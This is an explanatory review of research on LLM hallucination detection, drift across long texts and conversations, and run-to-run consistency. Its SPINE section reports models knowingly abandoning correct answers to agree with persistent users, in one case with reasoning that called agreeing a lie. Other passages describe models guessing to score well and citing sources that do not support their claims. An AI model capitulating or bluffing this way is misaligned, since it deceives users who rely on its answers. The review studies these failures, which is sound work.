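*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026 by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, presents a version of the guessing argument. It proves that a model should guess if it is scored only on accuracy, but it does not measure how many of today's hallucinations come from that pressure. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Current models also differ greatly in how often they abstain, although their developers compete on much the same tests, so grading is probably only part of the explanation.

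### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no training method can remove hallucinations completely. They treat a language model as a program that turns every input into an output, and assume that every input has exactly one correct output. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

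Their proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. They put every model at every stage of training in one numbered list and every possible question in another. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from the first model's output, the answer to question 2 differs from the second model's output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the answer to each question n instead differs from the outputs of all the first n models, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

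This proves that no model can match every conceivable set of correct answers. The proof constructs its correct answers from the models' own outputs, so it doesn't establish that a model must be wrong about birthdays or case law.

Because the definition allows only one correct output per question, it also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless that is the correct output. Kalai and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is right, this system never states a falsehood, but it hallucinates on almost every question by Xu and colleagues' definition.

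Both results are correct. The counterexample shows that a system can avoid false statements by refusing most requests, but it does not show that a generally useful assistant can. It is also compatible with the pretraining theorem, which implies that a model without errors must have a large δ. Further training can produce a large δ. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning.

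*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) offers another reply, which is that infinitely many errors need not matter if people hardly ever ask the questions that produce them. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many questions, but no user would notice.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a similar question about detectors. It proves that learning to detect hallucinations from correct statements alone is as hard as identifying an unknown language from example sentences, which theorists have long known to be very difficult. Reliable detection becomes possible if the detector also learns from errors that people have labelled. The proof assumes that the detector has as many examples as it needs, so it doesn't show how many labels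 a developer would have to collect.

### Semantic entropy

Labels are expensive, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do without them in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by looking only for wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. A model might, for instance, name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one attempt and a similar but wrong one on another. The researchers call these errors confabulations, which is confusing because Kim and colleagues use that word for errors that persist however the question is reworded.

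The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" share a group when the question is about the capital of France. A second language model makes these judgements.
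3. Estimate the probability of each group. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. The simpler "discrete" version, which needs only the text, uses the group's share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups.

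As an illustration with invented answers, suppose that a model says five times that a hospital opened in 1926, three times that it opened in 1962 and twice that it opened in 1952. Then

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If all ten answers give the same year, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If all ten answers have different meanings, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. The user decides how high the entropy must be before the system abstains, searches for evidence or shows a warning.

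Now suppose the hospital really opened in 1926, but the training text repeated a misprint and all ten answers say 1962. The entropy is again 0, as it would be if all ten were right. Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found a similar problem in *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 detectors. One of their methods, which looks for variation in a model's internal activity across ten answers, did worse than chance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They attribute this to myths varying less than other answers.

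The method can also raise false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. All were correct, but the grouping step separated them, so the method reported a confabulation. A question with many right answers, such as "Name a German city", would presumably also trigger a false alarm.

Researchers mostly measure a detector's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of question set and model. The same calculation without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. All six models date from 2023.

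A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. It could catch about 70% of wrong answers while flagging about 25% of right ones. If 40 out of 1,000 answers were wrong (an invented figure), it would catch 28 errors and raise 240 false alarms, so only about one flag in ten would mark a real error. That share falls further as the model makes fewer errors.

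Long answers need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ only because they cover different events. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, then split them into 150 claims. For each claim, software generated questions that the claim would answer and collected three new answers to each. It then computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it multiplies the number of requests.

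### Inflated scores for detectors

Testing a hallucination detector requires knowing which answers were actually wrong. Many studies have decided this with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this method with using GPT-4o-mini to judge correctness. One detector it tested relies on perplexity, which is high when an answer's tokens had low probabilities. For answers by the small model Mistral 7B to questions from Google searches, this detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under GPT-4o-mini. That is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Since guessing scores 0.5, the detector lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

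Semantic entropy was the most stable method. Its average score over three question sets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Much of the inflation came from answer length. Long answers score badly on ROUGE even when they are right, so a detector that responds to length appears to find errors. When the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, the AUROC on the same question set rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the facts had not changed. Length is still somewhat informative, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a few example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, against 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama the gap was wider, 0.721 against 0.773. A detector that takes ten times the computation is hard to justify if it does not clearly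 outperform answer length.

The study has its own weaknesses. To show that ROUGE is a poor guide, the researchers had people check 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as errors were really errors, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. But the researchers chose the sample to include many cases where the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE probably looks worse than it would on a random sample. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, which mixes a detector's ability to find false statements with its ability to find abstentions.

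### Checking claims against sources

Detecting errors that a model repeats across answers requires evidence from outside the model. A source checker splits an answer into claims, looks for a document that bears on each one, and has a model or a person decide whether the document supports it. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) reviews 116 works on correcting models during use and notes that agreement among repeated answers is not independent evidence that they are correct. The same applies when a model writes and answers questions about its own draft, because the answers draw on the same knowledge as the draft.

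Source checking requires only the model's text and a suitable collection of documents, but each claim takes at least one search and one comparison. It works best when the source is complete and authoritative, like the registries Churilov used to look up package names. Even then the matching can fail, as it did in the automatic stage of İlter's citation audit.

For ordinary facts, choosing a source becomes a problem. A passage may be out of date and, in Huang's example, name the previous holder of an office. Several documents that agree may all be copies of one article. Labelling each passage with its source helps only a little. In one experiment Huang cites, labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one question set and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

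Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, shows how a check can fail when sources disagree. The system blocks an answer if

1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

where A is the agreement among three answers, P is how stable the answer is when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the documents supplied with the question. Ten test questions came with two documents that contradicted each other, so the right response was to abstain. On its own, this check let 70% of the answers through for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models had picked one side and stuck to it. Even the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for those answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a score of 0.54, just under the limit.

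An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better. It removed every hallucination by these two models on all 50 test questions, but it also made them refuse one of the ten questions they could have answered. The test was small, the models are old, and C only counts matching words. A checker that looked for contradictions between the documents should do better.

### Reading probabilities and activations

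Some detectors use numbers that the model computes while it writes, so they need neither repeated answers nor searches. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes an entropy for each token in a single answer from the probabilities of the possible tokens at that step. The entropy is high when many tokens were about equally likely. The method compares the average and the highest entropy in the answer with the token entropies of answers known to be correct, then combines the two results into one score. On eight question sets and ten models, including GPT-4.1, it did about as well as methods that need five or more answers. It works only if the provider reveals token probabilities and, much like semantic entropy, it can miss false answers, because a false answer can consist entirely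 of high-probability tokens.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu are much less optimistic about token probabilities. In their tests, the average token probability scored between 0.48 and 0.56, close to guessing. They used different question sets, including the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which may explain part of the disagreement. Averaging also hides the single uncertain token that Villani and colleagues look for.

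A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its next token. To train one, a developer runs answers with known labels through the model, records the activations at one or more layers, and fits a formula that turns them into a probability of error. The developer needs the model's weights, or at least the provider's cooperation. Once trained, a probe adds little delay. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, the 2023 probe SAPLMA added 0.11 seconds per answer, and their own design, DRIFT, added 1.2 seconds. A probe can in principle also catch errors that the model repeats across answers, since it does not depend on disagreement between them.

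How well probes work depends heavily on the test. Four of the six question sets in the comparison put the answer text into the prompt, where differences in wording can reveal the label. A program that compared only wording and had no access to any model scored 0.98 on HaluEval, one of these four sets. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval, and 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

The remaining two sets use answers that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 over twelve models. The wording comparison reached 0.77, so not all of the probes' performance reflects something inside the model. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved passages, the two probes scored 0.46 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method there scored between 0.43 and 0.57,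 but their results table gives 0.78 for a probe that compares ten answers, so the task may not be as hard as they suggest.

Probes also transfer poorly between datasets. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.52 on RAGTruth, and one trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench. A hospital that bought a probe trained on trivia questions would have to test it again on newly labeled medical questions.

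| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Recent results | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Text only, in the discrete version | About ten more answers and 9 to 45 comparisons of meaning | AUROC of 0.73 and 0.77 for two small models (*The Illusion of Progress*) | Errors that the model repeats |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | Similar to methods that need several answers (Villani and colleagues) | Errors made of high-probability tokens |
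| Source checking | Text only, plus a trusted source | A search and a comparison for each claim | A simple check missed 7 of 10 conflicts between sources (Hintsanen) | Errors that the source shares or does not cover |
| Activation probe | Activations and labelled examples | 0.1 to 1.2 seconds | 0.88 on HaluBench, below 0.5 on RAGTruth (Hussain and Kantarcioglu) | Errors unlike those it was trained on |

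These results come from different models and questions, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Someone who uses a commercial model through its website can apply only the two that work from text alone. Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as the misprinted opening date. Running it on every answer and checking sources only when the score is high would save money but leave those errors undetected. Where a mistake could do serious harm, as with a drug dose or a court citation, the claim needs a source check even when its entropy is low.

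## Measuring semantic drift in long texts and conversations

A detector that examines one answer at a time cannot show whether errors become more common as a text or conversation goes on. Semantic drift can occur within a single text, over a conversation or through repeated rewriting. Each kind needs its own test, because a model that writes an accurate page may still abandon a correct answer after a user disputes it for ten messages.

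### Falling accuracy within a text

In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) had the model Llama 2 70B write 500 Wikipedia-style biographies. Software split each biography into individual facts, on average about 44, and checked them against Wikipedia. One biography correctly described Queen Suthida of Thailand as a former flight attendant, but then called her a former actress, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. The researchers define drift as a growing loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness, so a true but irrelevant fact also counts as an error.

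Their drift score looks for the point that best separates correct facts from later wrong ones:

SD = max over k of ½ × (cₖ/k + wₖ/(N − k))

N is the number of facts, k is the number before the split, cₖ is the number of those that are correct, and wₖ is the number of facts after the split that are wrong. The drift point is the value of k that gives the highest result. A text in which every correct fact comes before every wrong one scores 1.

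Suppose that a biography has ten facts, in the order right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right (an invented example). Four of the nine possible splits are:

| Split after fact | Correct before the split | Wrong after the split | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.56 |

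No other split does better than 0.79, so the drift point comes after the sixth fact.

Short texts with right and wrong facts in random order tend to score above the 0.5 or so that Spataru and colleagues expect, because the formula picks the highest-scoring of many splits. In a random order of these ten facts, a wrong one would come last 40% of the time, and a split just before it would score 0.83. The formula therefore lets the tester require a minimum number of facts on each side. But even with a minimum of three, about 15% of random orders score 0.79 or more, so ten facts are too few to establish drift.

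Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78 on its much longer biographies. To test whether chance could explain high scores, the researchers took the roughly 40% of biographies that scored at least 0.75 and shuffled the facts in each 1,000 times. The average chance of an equal or higher score was below 0.02 according to the main text, but below 0.02%, a hundred times smaller, according to the appendix. Either figure makes chance an unlikely explanation for those biographies' scores.

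The score is a poor measure of which model is more accurate. All the models averaged between 0.76 and 0.79, although the share of correct facts ranged from 25% for Falcon-7B to 54% for GPT-4. The score also does not identify the cause of the errors. Biographies usually open with the best-known facts, so later facts may be wrong because they are obscure rather than because the text is long.

If the errors come late, an obvious remedy is to stop early. For Llama 2 70B, this had the following effects:

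| Where the text stops | Facts per biography | Share of facts correct | Share of original correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the length limit | 44 | 45% | 100% |
| At the drift point | 10 | 82% | 42% |
| When the end marker is among the five likeliest tokens | 14 | 58% | 43% |
| When disagreement with other drafts has grown by half | 13 | 68% | 46% |

Finding the drift point requires knowing which facts are wrong, so the second row is a best case that no working system can reach. The last method compares each sentence with three other drafts of the same biography, which takes roughly ten times the computation of generating a biography normally. All these methods discard more than half of the correct facts. That may be acceptable for medical advice, where a false statement usually does more harm than a missing one, but not for a report that has to be complete. The models are from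 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the score can be used for any text whose facts someone can check.

### Instructions spread over several messages

People often explain what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how this affects model performance. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one message at a time.

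Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in complete form and ten times in pieces spread over several messages. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from complete instructions and 46% of the time from pieces. Scores dropped even though the models could make several attempts in the split version and succeeded if any attempt was right. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

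Laban and Hayashi also compared good and bad runs of the same task. They used the 90th percentile of a model's scores as its best performance, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. Best performance fell by only 16%, but unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied greatly from run to run, so a tester who tries each conversation once learns little.

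The models tended to propose a full solution before they had all the information, guess what was missing, and build on those guesses later. Setting the temperature to zero made answers to complete instructions much more consistent, but still left a gap of around 30 points in conversations. Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to cause the problem in both models that Laban and Hayashi tested with different numbers of pieces.

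Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models misread what the user wants and have not lost any ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide some support for this in *Found in Conversation*. They trained small open models to respond to instructions split across messages as they already responded to complete ones. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance without help from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also report that frontier models still had the problem in May 2026.

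Repeating the instructions helps only partly if the earlier conversation stays in place. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when the instructions were split across messages, 77% when the user also restated them all in a final message, and 91% when it received them as a single list in a new conversation. A user whose requirements have emerged gradually is therefore likely to get better results by collecting them in one message and starting a new conversation.

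### Unsupported claims in later answers

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures hallucinations over three turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. The tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and a model judge opens those sources, including PDF files, and reads the relevant passages. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or the source does not support it.

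The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search, in February 2026:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
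| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The first three rows are shares of cited claims, while the programming row is the share of whole responses that contain an invented package, function or similar error. The average combines these two measures, so it is not a share of either claims or responses. Both models now have successors, which may well do better.

Search mainly removed false references. On research papers, Claude Opus 4.5's reference errors fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of claims. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists will miss most of the remaining errors.

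In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3–20% of the false references from the first turn appeared again later. There could be other causes, since follow-up questions may be harder than the opening one. A tester could check this by asking the same follow-up question in a new conversation. In programming, the rate fell as conversations moved from broad requests to small repairs, which gave the models fewer opportunities to invent things.

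### Sustained disagreement

Most tests of whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees use short conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test, in which a language model plays a user who holds a mistaken view and will not change it. The simulated user answers each reply with a new one-sentence argument, using one of 24 tactics, such as an emotional appeal or plain contradiction. The conversation lasts up to 25 turns but ends early if the tested model "collapses" by stating the user's false belief as a general truth. Only softening the correct position does not count as collapse.

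One simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal electromagnetically, but abandoned this explanation at turn 12.

The test has 100 questions with a false factual assumption and 100 based on a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations that had collapsed by each turn. The figures for the factual questions include the 2–8% of conversations in which the first reply already failed to state the correct position.

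| Model | Facts, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

A five-turn test would have given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score on stereotypes. Short tests miss such failures partly because they offer fewer opportunities to fail. If a model has a probability q of collapsing at each turn, the probability that it has collapsed by turn T is

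1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

With q at 3%, this is 14% after five turns and 53% after 25, although the model is no weaker at the end than at the beginning. The factual results for GPT-5.6 Terra suggest a similar pattern. Between turns 6 and 10, it collapsed in 27% of the conversations that had survived until then, and in each later block of five turns it collapsed in 11–17% of those remaining. Its resistance did not decline steadily. A ten-turn test would have caught 45 of its 65 failures.

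Short tests also tend to use prewritten messages. Tang and colleagues found that a user who responded to the model's arguments caused substantially more collapses than a fixed script.

For models whose reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning about the traffic lights described agreeing as a lie. These failures are therefore often sycophancy rather than missing knowledge, and a test of what the model knows would not detect them.

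The rates do not predict what ordinary users will see, since few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. They also depend on the model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which scored its own replies along with the others. A person who checked 100 verdicts, half of them collapses, disagreed with 12. If all 12 were wrongly labeled collapses, about a quarter of the collapse verdicts would be wrong. An error of that size would lower the rates but not remove the large differences between models.

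Withdrawing a false claim does not necessarily undo its effect on a model's answers. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user argue for wrong answers with seven small open models, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. The user then admitted the mistake, or the model received an instruction to ignore the earlier messages or check its own answer. Each of these repairs restored the original behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Deleting the argument restored it in all 14, and replacing the argument with a neutral summary did so in 11. Larger models may recover better, but the design is useful for models of any size because it compares each answer with the same model's answer in a conversation without the argument.

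### Repeated rewriting

In many organisations, one model summarises a document, another translates the summary and a third turns it into an email. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested such chains, mainly by having models translate a text repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input. The repeated processing distorted information. Some chains mixed several languages and models to see how much this sped up the distortion. Lower temperatures and prompts to stay close to the text reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

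Small losses add up quickly. If each rewriting preserved 98% of the facts (an invented figure), about 82% would remain after ten rewritings. A tester who compared each version only with the previous one would find 98% of the facts preserved each time and miss the cumulative loss.

A common automatic way to compare the latest version with the original uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

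cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This measure works well for finding texts about the same subject but is poor at detecting changed facts. If "Take 5 mg once a day" becomes "Take 50 mg once a day", the two sentences get nearly the same embedding, because the other words are identical and "5 mg" and "50 mg" appear in much the same kinds of text. A change that moves an embedding by a tenth of its length, at right angles to its original direction, still leaves a similarity of 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. A harmless paraphrase such as "The daily dose is 5 mg" can easily move it further, and a threshold strict enough to catch the wrong dose would then also flag the paraphrase.

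The link with accuracy can be weak. In Spataru and colleagues' experiment, the best warning signal used embeddings to compare each sentence with other drafts. Its correlation with factual accuracy was −0.41, so it accounted for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy.

It is better to compare the claims themselves, with special attention to the details that change a meaning without changing the subject:

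| Detail | Original | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Number or unit | "Take 5 mg" | "Take 50 mg" |
| Negation | "Do not take with alcohol" | "Take with alcohol" |
| Certainty | "The hospital may close a ward" | "The hospital is closing a ward" |
| Condition | "if funding falls" | (missing) |

Simple software can compare numbers, names and dates if it converts units first, so that it does not flag "0.005 g" as a change from "5 mg". A person or a model judge needs to compare the other details, and should check in both directions. If the original has 20 claims and the latest version has 18, of which 16 match, then 80% of the original claims have survived and the original supports 89% of the current ones. A short summary will always do badly on the first figure, so before the first rewrite someone should list the claims that every version must keep, such as the dose, and check those separately.

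## Testing consistency across repeated runs and model versions

A model that answers a question correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow, even if no user has disputed its answer. The output may have varied at random, or the provider may have changed the model. To distinguish between the two, a tester first has to know how much the answers vary when the model stays the same.

### Right once or right every time

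Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. In four attempts, it is almost certain to be right at least once (1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99%) but has only a 66% chance of being right all four times (0.9⁴). Researchers call the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k are correct pass^k. With one attempt, both equal ordinary accuracy.

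Pass@k is suitable when there is a way to identify a correct attempt. For example, a programmer with good automatic tests can generate four versions of a function and keep one that passes. Pass^k is more suitable when people rely on every answer, as with a hospital chatbot that tells thousands of patients how to prepare for the same operation.

To estimate either figure, a tester runs the question n times and counts the correct answers, c. The formulas then consider every possible way to pick k of those n runs:

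pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. For six runs and k = 4:

| Correct runs out of 6 | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If one of six runs fails, pass^4 falls from 100% to 33%, while pass@4 stays at 100%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give a pass^4 of 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

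### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied these measures to 544 easy prompts. One shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers, who work at Google, ran every prompt six times on 18 models, without search or other tools. Here are five of the models, at their highest tested reasoning effort:

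| Model | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Whole family right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The last column shows the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, 16 runs in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged only 85.8% on this measure.

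This is a large drop, but independent errors would have caused a much larger one. The five models' accuracy averages about 97%. If every run had its own 3% chance of failing, all 16 would succeed only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time, compared with the observed 85.8%. Independent errors would give a figure close to the observed one, 0.97⁴ = 88.5%, only if each of a family's four prompts had been run once.

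The errors must therefore cluster, mostly within single prompts. The five models' average pass^4 on a single prompt is 95.5%, well above the 88.5% that four independent runs would give. A model that gets a prompt right once usually gets it right again, and its errors are concentrated in a few prompts. Results on different prompts in a family are much closer to independent. Raising each model's pass^4 to the fourth power gives an average of 83%, only a little below the actual figure of 85.8%.

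This affects what a user can do about errors. GPT-6.2 Astra has almost the same pass@4 and pass^4, so it fails on about 2% of the prompts nearly every time. Asking it again, or taking the majority of several answers, would rarely help. Rewording the question might help, because when a leading model failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic, so a second attempt would often succeed. On average over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the family measure comes from prompts that a model failed all six times.

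Because of this clustering, one run on each of 100 prompts gives a far better estimate of a model's accuracy than 100 runs of one prompt. Including variants of a prompt also helps, because some are unexpectedly hard. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with failures in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts together caused only 11 failures.

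The reasoning setting also affects scores. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 63.1% at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. Almost all its gain on mathematical and algorithmic tasks was in consistency, and its family score on those tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On vision tasks, its family score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. About three quarters of all the wrong answers came from misreading images. The text-only families, where the nine best models scored 83% to 97%, are more relevant to someone who needs a model only for text.

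None of these figures estimates how often models fail on everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a trial panel had failed it, so the test is harder for models than an ordinary set of easy questions. They also counted refusals as failures. If they had counted refused and cut-off answers as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

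The study does not show that people are more consistent than models either, because its four human participants tried each original prompt only once and were not asked to answer the variants. They were right 90.8% of the time on the prompts kept for the final test, but this figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four solved. The best models scored higher than this on single attempts.

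### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should give the same text every time. In practice the text often varies, as Sarkar (2026) points out in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, citing earlier experiments.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

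A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. The server's load can therefore shift a token's probability very slightly. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ completely.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch of requests being processed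 together, all 1,000 responses were the same, but they took longer to generate. Customers of a commercial model can't make this change, because the provider runs the servers.

Two answers can differ and both be accurate, as when one gives a location as Queens and the other as New York City. Sarkar asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in each of a set of prompts several times, and measured the overlap between lists as the share of items in either list that appeared in both. Average overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 across models. But the models ranked differently when Sarkar compared their lists with the correct annotations, so the most consistent model was not necessarily the most accurate.

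### How far a score moves by chance

Random variation in a model's answers makes its test scores vary between runs. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) gave one model the same 150 mathematics problems ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Scores ranged from 81.3% (122 correct answers) to 86.0% (129 correct answers), and they differed by at least three percentage points in ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs. Anyone who ran the test only once before and once after an update could easily have reported a decline that did not exist.

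The scores would have varied even more if every answer were an independent draw. With an average score of 84% on 150 problems, independent draws would give a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the ten scores is only about 1.7. As in Humanity's First Exam, many problems probably have nearly the same outcome in every run, and only the rest vary. The 3.0 figure is still the one to use when estimating how well the model would do on other problems of this kind, because a different selection of 150 could be easier or harder.

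Model rankings can also change with the choice of test prompts. Sarkar repeatedly drew new samples from the test prompts and ranked the eight models on each sample. The least stable model kept last place in 99% of the samples, but the top model kept first place in only 68%, and the middle four each kept their places in 27% to 48%. Such a ranking can rule out the worst model, but it is weak evidence that the top model is worth paying much more for.

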